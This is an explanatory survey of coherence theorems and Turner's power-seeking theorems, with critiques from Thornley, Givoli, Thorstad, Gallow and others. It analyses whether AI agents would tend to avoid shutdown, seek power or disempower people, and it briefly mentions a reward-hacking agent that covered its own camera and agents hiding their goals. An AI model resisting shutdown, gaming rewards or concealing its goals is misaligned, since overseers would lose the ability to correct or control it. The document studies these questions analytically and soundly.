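The passages Thornley collected differ in what they claim. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro says that a theorem in economics shows a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that waste its resources. Yudkowsky wrote that if we can't see your behaviour as fitting expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". Both are close to step 1, and neither indicates that Completeness is a condition. Other passages refer only to "coherence arguments", which needn't be theorems. But Habryka has a point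 that the title "There are no coherence theorems" is itself an overstatement to a reader who counts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as one.

Yudkowsky offered what he considered a counterexample. To deal with incomplete preferences, he would swap any two goods between which the agent had no preference, in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, since the agent would presumably not object. He argued that this, combined with the complete class theorem, gives a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent with his policy would object. Yudkowsky then compared the argument to pointing at a rock and saying that the theorem doesn't apply to it because a rock has no preferences. Thornley replied that one can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, in which case its preferences are complete.

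Yudkowsky asked for an example of an agent that steers the future powerfully, lacks a utility function and still isn't dominated. He added that an agent can be dominated by passing up free money as well as by losing what it has. Thornley's policy was designed to prevent losses, so the request was fair, and later work addressed it.

### Contracts between subagents

In 2019, John Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences can be harmless, as in a committee that changes course only when every member agrees. He withdrew the claim in June 2023, crediting Nate Soares with changing his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. In its example, John and David have to share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping.

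| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't reach pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could sign a contract to give up their vetoes, but if anchovy-to-pepperoni offers are much more common than mushroom-to-anchovy offers, David would lose too much anchovy. The contract therefore leaves it to chance whether each man gives up his veto, with the probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom.

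Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". They call their argument intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and they list several problems with it. In their example, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They must also share the same beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no probabilities that suit them both.

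Thornley replied that the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he called a "myopic veto rule". The rule does lead to dominated strategies. For example, an agent with the egg might be able to swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Under the veto rule, it refuses the album and never gets the dollar. An agent that looks ahead can make both swaps without signing any contract.

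### Petersen's theorems

Two months later, Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gave a general rule for looking ahead. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still open to it and that its preferences allow. Among these it picks one that no other such plan was strictly better than at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, so the result covers the free money that Yudkowsky had asked about. In place of transitivity, the proof needs only the weaker condition that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference. The result also holds when the agent is uncertain about what will happen, if it uses backward induction (working out the last choice first).

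When outcomes are uncertain, though, people can disagree about what an agent with gaps in its preferences ought to prefer. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album. You may have the left box, or the right box and a dollar. However the coin landed, you are comparing the egg with the album, with a dollar added to whichever is in the right box, and you have no preference. But both boxes give the same chances of the egg and the album, and the right box comes with a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that you are rationally required to prefer the right box.

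Avoiding losses might still come at the price of the gaps themselves. An agent that has once turned down B for A must from then on act as if it prefers A to anything worse than B. After enough choices of this kind, it might behave just like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen proves that this doesn't happen if the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes. If new outcomes do appear, some gaps may close in practice, but there is a limit. Sort the outcomes into groups so that the agent can compare any two in the same group and none in different groups. At least one outcome from each group remains open to arbitrary choice, however many choices the agent faces. (This part does assume transitivity, and it leaves out chance events.)

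For cases where the agent knows its situation, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument. A mule that can't compare hay with water picks one arbitrarily, say hay, and walks towards it. An onlooker can then predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. Wentworth tentatively objected that this only moves the problem to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had the complete preferences that fit the plan.

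The objection matters because it could undermine Thornley's proposed use for the gaps. Habryka had challenged him to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that wasn't "very dumb". Nuño Sempere suggested a system for which working out every preference would take too many resources, and one that copies human values, including their gaps. Thornley's own answer was *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they will be useful but won't resist being switched off. If Wentworth is right, such an agent might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the off button, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen's theorems don't settle whether it would, because they concern which plans an agent may pick at the outset, and Wentworth's worry is about what it does afterwards.

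The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails. The paper appeared online in 2023 and in a 2025 volume of *Philosophical Studies*. Bales thinks the way the argument fails helps us work out how to model advanced AI. The subject was still being discussed in May 2026, when a LessWrong post, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, linked to Petersen's article.

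### From "representable" to "goal-directed"

Charlie Steiner, one of Thornley's critics, pointed out that an agent following Thornley's policy looks from the outside as if it assigns equal value to the options it has no preference between. Another critic, Lucius, argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so all that matters is whether some utility function fits what the agent does.

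Thornley answered with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it is wasting money, and one would expect a more advanced version to stop. But it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so predicting what it will do next requires an assumption about what it cares about.

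In 2018, Shah had shown in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that without such an assumption, any behaviour fits some utility function, provided that utility functions can assign numbers to whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that only turns on the spot maximizes expected utility if the function assigns 1 to every history in which it turns at every moment and 0 to every other history. The same method works for any rule for choosing actions. Even an agent with preferential gaps then counts as a maximizer, because the function describes its actions rather than its preferences between eggs and albums.

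So step 3 of the coherence argument could be true of every advanced AI without helping us predict what any of them will do. The worrying conclusion is that they will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), replying to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains this as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The turning robot isn't goal-directed in any interesting sense.

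One way to give the claim content is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. Wentworth did this in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024). In that post, an agent moves between states, each action has a single certain result, and only the final state has any value. Some behaviour then fits no interesting utility function. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. Staying in a state is optimal only if no other state is worth more. Since this applies to every state, the agent can be maximizing utility only if all states are worth the same to it.

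This is a real constraint, but it doesn't restore the penalty in step 1. An agent with preferential gaps between all the final states could also stay where it is and never end up with anything worse by its own preferences. The set-up also assumes Completeness, because it assigns a number to each final state. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complained that people switch between two claims. The first, that an observer can represent an AI as a utility maximizer, is hard to object to. The second is that the AI will look like a maximizer "internally", or in how it uses some limited set of resources. That claim is alarming, but the commenter thought nobody had properly argued for it. Shah thinks, and Thornley agrees, that a case for AI risk has to explain why an AI would have goals at all, and that there are plausible explanations that don't depend on coherence theorems.

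## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The power-seeking theorems assume what the coherence theorems were supposed to show, that an agent pursues a goal consistently. The goal is a reward function, and the agent follows an optimal policy for it. Turner and colleagues asked how much we can infer about that policy from the environment alone, without knowing the reward function. They proved that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward functions.

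### An environment with eight states

Turner and colleagues explain their results with a small environment. From Start, the agent can move to Off, to a hall on the left or to a hall on the right. Off represents shutdown, and an agent that enters it stays there forever. The left hall opens onto two rooms, L1 and L2. In L1 the agent can stay or move to L2, but from L2 it has to return to L1 at the next step. The right hall opens onto R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either room or move between them. Once the agent leaves Start or a hall, it can't return.

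The paper represents the future each policy produces by the discounted time the agent spends in each state. With a discount rate of 0.5, an agent that starts in L1 and stays there spends 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 units of time in it. If it alternates between L1 and L2, it spends 4/3 in L1 and 2/3 in L2. The policy's total reward is the time in each state multiplied by that state's reward, summed over all states.

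An agent in L1 has only these two futures. An agent in R1 has three, because it can stay, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to R2 and stay there. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns both futures from L1 into futures from R1. The futures from R1 therefore "contain a copy" of those from L1, with one left over. In general, a set A of futures contains a copy of a set B if you can swap some states in pairs so that every future in B exactly matches a future in A, including the timing.

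### POWER

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s at a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some probability distribution, and R(s) is the reward in s. V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward an agent can collect from s onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the rest of the total into a weighted average per step. Without it, the totals would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

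Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in Off gets the same reward at every step, and that reward is 1/2 on average, so Off has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in R1 can spend the rest of its time in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The higher of the two rewards is 2/3 on average, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3.

L1's POWER is in between. If L2 has a higher reward than L1, the agent can be in L2 only at every other step. It therefore gets the higher of the two rewards at odd-numbered steps and L1's own reward at even-numbered steps, which gives L1 a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At a discount rate of 0.5, the odd-numbered steps carry two-thirds of the weight, so the POWER is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.61. A higher γ gives the even-numbered steps more weight, so the POWER falls, approaching 7/12 (about 0.58)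 as γ approaches 1.

All these numbers depend on the reward distribution. If the reward is certain to be 1 in Off and 0 everywhere else, then Off has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0.

### What "most" means

Since some reward functions will always favour Off, the theorems can't cover all of them. They count relabellings instead. Option X beats option Y for most reward functions if, for every reward function one might start with,

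(number of relabellings under which X is strictly better) ≥ (number under which Y is strictly better).

Relabellings under which X and Y do equally well count for neither. (The paper states the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, which one can relabel in the same way. A single known reward function is a special case.)

This condition can be quite weak. Placing a reward of 1 in one of the eight states and 0 in the others gives eight relabellings. An agent at Start should go right in the three where the reward is in the right hall, R1 or R2, and left in the three where it is in the left hall, L1 or L2. If the reward is in Start or Off, neither direction has an advantage. The three-to-three tie between right and left is enough to satisfy the condition.

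If two of the states now have a reward of 1 and the discount rate is 0.5, only going right is optimal for 9 of the 28 relabellings, only going left is optimal for 6, and the two tie for the other 13. Going right is therefore strictly better more often than going left, but for less than a third of the relabellings. Turner and colleagues prove that, in every case, X is at least as good as Y for at least half of the relabellings. Here, going right is at least as good as going left for 22 of the 28, including ties.

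Few designers would choose to reward an agent for standing in a hall, but such a reward counts as much as one for reaching a room. The pairwise comparisons also don't imply a ranking. For most distributions Off has no more POWER than L1, and for most L1 has no more than R1, but according to a footnote in the paper, most distributions need not put all three in that order. The relabellings that support one comparison may differ from those that support the other.

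### The swapping argument

The proofs rest on a single idea. Let R be a reward function for which going left is strictly better than going right, and let R′ be the same function after each state on the left has swapped rewards with its counterpart on the right. Write left(R) for the highest total reward the agent can get by going left under R, and so on. Then

left(R′) ≤ right(R) < left(R) ≤ right(R′).

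The middle inequality is the assumption that R favours left. The last inequality holds because every future on the left has a copy on the right, so whatever the agent could collect on the left before the swap, it can collect on the right afterwards. The first holds for the same reason, with the swap reversed. So R′ favours right.

Every relabelling that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. No two share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original relabelling. So at least as many relabellings favour right as favour left. The argument doesn't work in the other direction, because staying in R2 forever has no counterpart on the left.

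### The main results and their conditions

All the results concern environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can tell what state it is in and the reward depends only on the state. The effects of actions may be random.

Proposition 6.9 is about a choice between two actions, a and b, in a state s. Its main condition is that the futures which begin with a contain a copy of those which begin with b. It has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

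- If the agent can't return to s after taking b, then a leads to at least as much POWER as b on average, for most distributions over reward functions with bounded rewards.
- If the agent can get from s to the states that may follow a or b only by taking a or b at once (or an action with identical effects), then a is at least as likely as b to be optimal, for most distributions over reward functions.

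Both conclusions hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If one of the futures left over on a's side is also the single best future for some reward function, the reverse claims are false at rates strictly between 0 and 1. Ties are then possible for some reward functions, but not for all of them. Going right from Start meets all these conditions. Turner and colleagues concede that few environments have symmetries this exact.

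Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply because it concerns only agents that maximize their average reward per step in the long run. For such an agent, nothing that happens on the way matters. What counts is the pattern it settles into, meaning the share of its time that it ends up spending in each state. Take two sets of patterns that the agent can reach from s. The theorem has two conditions:

- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.
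- The states in these two sets don't appear in any other reachable pattern that could be the single best one for some reward function.

It follows that, for most distributions, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal pattern. As before, the reverse claim is false if the larger set has a pattern left over that could be the single best.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to shutdown. Suppose the agent can reach at least two states with certainty and stay in each forever. Then for each of these states, under most distributions, settling into some other pattern is at least as likely to be optimal as staying there. If there are at least three such states, the reverse claim is false. In the example, the agent can stay forever in Off, L1, R1 or R2, so policies that maximize average reward tend not to end up in Off. The agent cannot leave Off, so these policies also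 tend not to enter it.

The last step works only for states that the agent can't leave. If a robot can idle in the middle of a room, the corollary implies that optimal robots tend not to stay there forever, though they may still pass through. Turner and colleagues also apply the corollary to a position in *Pac-Man* where going left means running into a ghost and dying. They keep the rules of the game but vary the reward function, so it usually has nothing to do with the normal score. For most reward functions, avoiding immediate death is still best because a living player can reach thousands of other final positions.

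### Limits that the paper states

An action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal, so the theorems are not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a state from which it can go on to settle in any of three states, and the other to a state from which it can settle in only two of those three. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the first state has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, and the second has 2/3. But for an agent that gives the future almost full weight, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. It is optimal when the extra state is the best of the three, and otherwise the agent reaches the best state sooner through the other action.

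A theorem about where an agent will end up does not necessarily show which action it will take. It does at what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road, where the actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

The results about shutdown also don't fully extend to discount rates just below 1. POWER changes smoothly as the rate approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. The paper leaves the matching claim about which actions are optimal to future work. It also says that irregular randomness can make the symmetry conditions hard to meet.

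Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to take power away from others. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so an arbitrary relabelling is a poor guide to what a designer will write, though they suspect that bad reward functions may be hard to avoid. Critics such as Thorstad, and later Turner himself, have questioned the theorems' relevance to real systems more strongly.

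### Agents that don't maximize anything

A year later, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. It returned to Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table counts how many of the six make Pac-Man more likely to survive than to die, under different rules for choosing an outcome.

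| How the agent chooses | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among outcomes with a utility of 3 or more | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all three outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An agent that always picks the worst outcome survives as often as one that always picks the best. The tendency to survive therefore comes from there being two ways to survive and only one to die, not from the agent being good at getting what it values.

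The general condition is that the rule for choosing is "retargetable". Suppose the rule takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable n times from A to B if there are n ways of rearranging parameters, each of which makes the rule favour B whenever it favoured A before. The rearranged parameters must all be allowed and all be different. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for any parameter, at least n times as many of its rearrangements then make the rule favour B as make it favour A. They prove this by counting, since each parameter that makes the rule favour A can be matched with n of its own that make it favour B. An agent that always picks death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

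This also gives a stronger bound for the environment with eight states. If Off is the best state to settle in under some reward function, swapping Off's reward with that of L1, R1 or R2 gives three different reward functions under which Off is not the best. Avoiding Off therefore maximizes average reward for at least three-quarters of the relabellings of every reward function, compared with at least half under the earlier theorem. With n other states to settle in, the fraction is at least n/(n + 1), so it approaches 1 as the number of alternatives to shutdown grows.

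Applying the theorem requires knowing what the agent is choosing between. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another video game, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If an agent takes the first action with the highest reward, at least four times as many relabellings lead it to do something else as lead it to climb down. If every other action were fatal, this agent would tend to die, while an agent that chose between final outcomes would tend to climb down and live. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of agent less worrying, but also less useful.

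For real learning algorithms, Turner and Tadepalli offer arguments and speculation more than proofs. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the game's first room. Changing the rewards for collecting items outside that room can't make it leave, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. A later algorithm that explores the whole level probably is. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful training method can teach many different tasks.

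### Agents shaped by training

Training favours goals that fit what the trainers rewarded, rather than picking from all possible relabellings. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take this into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider every reward function for which the trained agent's behaviour in the training situations is optimal, and call these the training-compatible goals. In the game *CoinRun*, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end are both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, a trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

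Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards in states that never came up in training don't affect behaviour in training, so swapping them turns one compatible goal into another. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes carrying on the better choice, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward repeatedly. If there are n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which for nine states means at least nine goals in ten.

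The conditions are demanding:

- The agent learns a goal in training, and that goal is equivalent to a reward function.
- Every training-compatible goal is equally likely to be the one it learns.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- From the new situation, the agent can't reach any state that it visited in training.
- The discount rate is high enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one.

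The last condition is often mild. If the agent first reaches a state at the third step and can then stay there, any discount rate above about 0.62 is enough. The ban on negative rewards matters because if every step gave a negative reward until shutdown, the agent could do best by shutting down immediately. Shutdown is also at a disadvantage here because it ends the agent's rewards, whereas in the environment with eight states, an agent in Off keeps collecting Off's reward forever.

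The nine-in-ten figure is a probability only if training picks a compatible goal at random. Krakovna and Kramar call this a simplifying assumption and leave the question of how likely it is to hold to later work. If training tends to produce goals that favour shutdown in new situations, the count of compatible goals will still be correct, but it won't predict what the agent does.

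## What the power-seeking theorems leave open about real AI systems

An argument from the power-seeking theorems to the conclusion that "advanced AI will try to disempower people" needs at least five claims that nobody has proved.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| In finite environments with the right symmetry, keeping options open is optimal for most relabellings of any reward function. | Proved |
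| The situations that real AI systems face have this symmetry, or nearly have it. | Assumed, with informal support |
| Training produces systems that consistently pursue goals. | Assumed |
| The goals it produces favour keeping options open about as often as relabelled goals do. | Assumed |
| Keeping options open in the real world means gathering resources at other agents' expense. | Conjectured in 2021 |
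| Systems will go on doing this until people permanently lose control. | Assumed |

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that things such as power would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue money, but very few want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. The argument about disempowerment depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Thorstad argues the theorems don't establish.

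### Chance, reversible actions and action logs

Ofer Givoli argued in exchanges with Turner on LessWrong that the 2021 paper's theorems cover fewer environments than readers would assume. He estimated that he had spent more than 40 hours on the paper.

One of his objections is that chance can keep the theorems from applying. They require the larger set of futures to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including the probabilities. Suppose that one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves at random. If Pac-Man runs into a ghost, he is certain to stay dead. If he survives, no policy is certain to lead to any particular final position, because the position includes the ghost's location. So no future that begins with surviving is a copy of being dead forever, and the theorems don't apply, even though surviving leaves far more futures open.

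Turner answered that environments which almost have the right symmetry should almost obey the theorems. He argued informally that if rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a small change in the available futures should make only a small difference to how often an action is optimal. This is plausible, but he didn't prove it, and it's unclear whether a game with a random ghost is close enough to one without for the argument to apply.

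Givoli's next example was a one-way street with five parking spaces, the last of which stands for shutdown. At each space, a car can park or drive on to the next, but it can't go back. If the rewards are random and only the long run matters, a car in the first space should drive on four times out of five, because that is how often the best space is further along. Yet driving on lowers its POWER from 5/6 to 4/5.

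Turner replied that the theorem about optimal actions doesn't apply here. It requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and a car that stays put for now can still drive on later. He added that the theorems are right that the car usually doesn't end up in the last space.

The same problem arises with any action an agent can undo, since after undoing it the agent can still do everything else. This matters little for shutdown, which is irreversible by definition, but more for the conjecture about resources, because an agent can often delay gathering resources or give them up again.

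Turner and Givoli also disagreed about a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase, because doing so reduces the robot's options. Givoli pointed out that if you swap "intact" and "broken" in every reward function, each one that favours an intact vase becomes one that favours a broken vase, and those that favour neither stay the same. Turner then claimed only that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, but Givoli didn't accept that either.

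Givoli's most general objection was about how to describe an environment. Someone could add a log of the agent's past actions to every state. Nothing else about the world would change, but no two courses of action would ever lead to the same state. If the agent always has the same number of actions to choose from, and rewards are independent and random, every state then has the same POWER. (The log has to go on recording the agent's choices even after something has destroyed its body, which Turner thought unrealistic.)

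Turner agreed that in such an environment most reward functions wouldn't favour any particular kind of action. But he replied that most of them would reward arbitrary sequences of actions, and that people don't want to give an AI goals like that. He is surely right, but his reply replaces "most reward functions" with "most reward functions of the sort people might use", and the theorems don't show which those are.

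Turner accepted that the paper should explain more clearly where its theorems apply. Givoli also advised against citing it as a formal proof of a core argument about alignment. Turner agreed, but thought the paper's caveats had made the advice unnecessary.

### Dreamland

Thorstad changes the world instead of its description to show how much the result depends on counting states. He replaces Off, the single shutdown state, with Dreamland, a network of states. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave it. In each state, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

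Suppose Dreamland, with ten states, replaces the single Off state, so the environment grows from eight states to 17. There are then 17 ways to put a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in all the others. An agent that maximizes its average reward should enter Dreamland in ten of these cases and go to one of the ordinary rooms in four. In the other three, the choice makes no difference. When Off was a single state, four cases favored the rooms and one favored Off.

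If the theorems are a good guide to real systems, engineers could make most systems harmless by offering them a Dreamland. But if a clever system would recognize that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what it will do. So the fact that shutdown is only one state wouldn't show that a system will avoid it.

Turner had already considered a similar trick, splitting Pac-Man's death into an astronomical number of variants. If reward functions could tell the variants apart, he wrote, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately. But he thought that real agents couldn't tell them apart, and that an agent's design determines which states it can distinguish.

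This answers the complaint that the count is arbitrary, but it doesn't help with a Dreamland that engineers have built and whose states the agent can distinguish. A defender of the theorems could say that real systems will have goals about the outside world, where outcomes differ in ways relevant to those goals, and not about the number of sheep. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would find all of Dreamland equally worthless. This claim about which goals systems will have seems reasonable, but no count of states supports it.

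### Which goals training produces

In the original environment with eight states, Thorstad imagines an agent that values Off at 3, the two left-hand rooms at 2, the two right-hand rooms at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. If the 3 and one of the 1s were swapped, it would go right instead. Avoiding Off gives the highest average reward for at least three-quarters of all relabellings, but the agent still shuts down because it acts on the values it has.

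The count therefore matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with different values from the same list. Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half of the relabellings favour robbery. If he adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, three-quarters of the relabellings favour some crime. Yet lengthening the list of crimes doesn't make it more likely that he would have grown up to be a criminal.

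Turner replied to such worries by treating a relabelling as a way designers might get a goal wrong. He argued that there are often many more ways to misspecify a goal so that it favours seeking power than ways to specify one that doesn't. He compared the problem to the computer game Minesweeper, where a player has to clear squares without knowing which ones hide mines. His theorems are like a proof that, for every square, either it or its mirror image hides a mine. If the player has a method of picking safe squares, the mirror image of that method will pick squares with mines. Likewise, for any safe goal, some ways of mixing up its rewards will make it unsafe.

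Turner also argued that a preference for simple goals wouldn't rule out the unsafe ones. If a short program computes a goal that favours shutdown, a slightly longer program can compute the same goal and then swap the relevant states, producing a goal that favours keeping options open. If the swap takes ten extra bits of code and each extra bit halves a goal's probability, then goals that favour keeping options open are, taken together, at least 1/1,024 as likely as goals that don't. Turner expected the true ratio to be much higher. He later corrected the argument because the extra code also has to describe the environment, so the guarantee gets weaker as the environment gets more complex.

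These arguments give good reason not to assume that a goal is safe because it is simple or nearly right. They don't show how likely a dangerous mistake is, because designers don't make mistakes by shuffling rewards at random. A careless engineer might reward a delivery robot for speed and forget about pedestrians, but probably wouldn't swap the rewards for a delivered parcel and a burning van.

Concern may not require a precise probability. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he also says he has given no argument that the goals of real systems will be anything close to random.

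Thorstad accepts that training sometimes produces the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered was rewarded for having few dry ones in view, so it put a bucket over its head. But a system can be misaligned without being dangerous, for instance by caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad thinks that existing examples fall far short of what an argument for catastrophe needs, and that systems that understand morality are less likely to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said no and gave moral reasons.

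That is fairly weak evidence. A model may know the right answer but not act on it during a long task, and Thorstad himself notes that an agent with bad goals may have an incentive to hide them.

In 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, made an argument about plans instead of goals. He imagined picking a plan at random, favoring shorter ones, from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical feat, such as simulating a whole brain. He argued that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, and that the danger therefore comes from the task rather than the agent.

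Turner has since replied that picking plans at random by length is an assumption about how an AI chooses. An AI that is averse to lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people. Whether a system will give up what it must to succeed safely depends on the system, though the world determines how much that is. Turner still allows for the weaker claim that training a system very hard for success may by default make it choose dangerous plans, because there are so many of them.

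### Predictions about agents with unknown goals

Some philosophers have asked how much we could predict about an agent without knowing its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. She may care about how she achieves something as well as what she achieves. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

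Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, because the expected value of an uncertain act is an average over several results and so is rarely very high or very low.

For example, suppose Sia can either shut herself down, which has one certain result, or choose one of two activities, each with two equally likely results. If the values of all five results are independent draws from the same bell curve, she will choose shutdown about 37 percent of the time and each activity about 32 percent. She is still more likely to stay active than to shut down, but the odds are lower than the two to one that counting the options would suggest. Gallow notes that if an agent is novel and disruptive enough, keeping it running may leave more to chance than shutting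 it down.

Gallow finds two other biases: towards preserving Sia's current desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such, and concludes that the biases he did find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Even these biases are open to question. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. And acts that give Sia more choices later also tend to be less predictable, so the bias towards them can conflict with the bias towards predictable acts. Gallow told a critic that he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular case.

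The weakest part of the model is probably its assumption that how much Sia values one possible world reveals nothing about how much she values any other. One critic pointed out that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one, so a factory would be useful to it in many situations. Gallow replied that anyone who rejects his way of spreading probabilities over desires should say which one to use instead. That is a fair request, and answering it requires knowing something about how the agent came to have its desires.

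Tarsney gets results that are more favourable to instrumental convergence. His agents care only about final outcomes, and their goals are random in a looser sense: no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, no goal is impossible, and the agents are not indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that if one option leaves open everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If that option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

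Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that stays active could still choose to do nothing, with the same result as being destroyed, so it gives up no outcome by surviving. But for Sia, being destroyed and choosing to do nothing are different worlds, and she may care about the difference. Whether survival is a convergent goal in these models therefore depends partly on what agents can care about, as Givoli's action log example suggested.

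Tarsney also limits his own result by proving that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one agents with random goals will tend to choose. His example works with three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

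| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is content with every outcome but one wants the power to prevent that outcome, while an agent that is content with only one outcome wants the power to bring it about. If each had to choose between these two powers, no single ranking of the options by how much power they give would predict both choices. To predict an agent's choice, we would need to know which kind of agent it is likely to be.

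### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Even if a system tries to keep its options open, it need not try to take anything from people. Thorstad argues that resistance to shutdown would explain why people can't just switch off a system that is already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try to disempower them in the first place.

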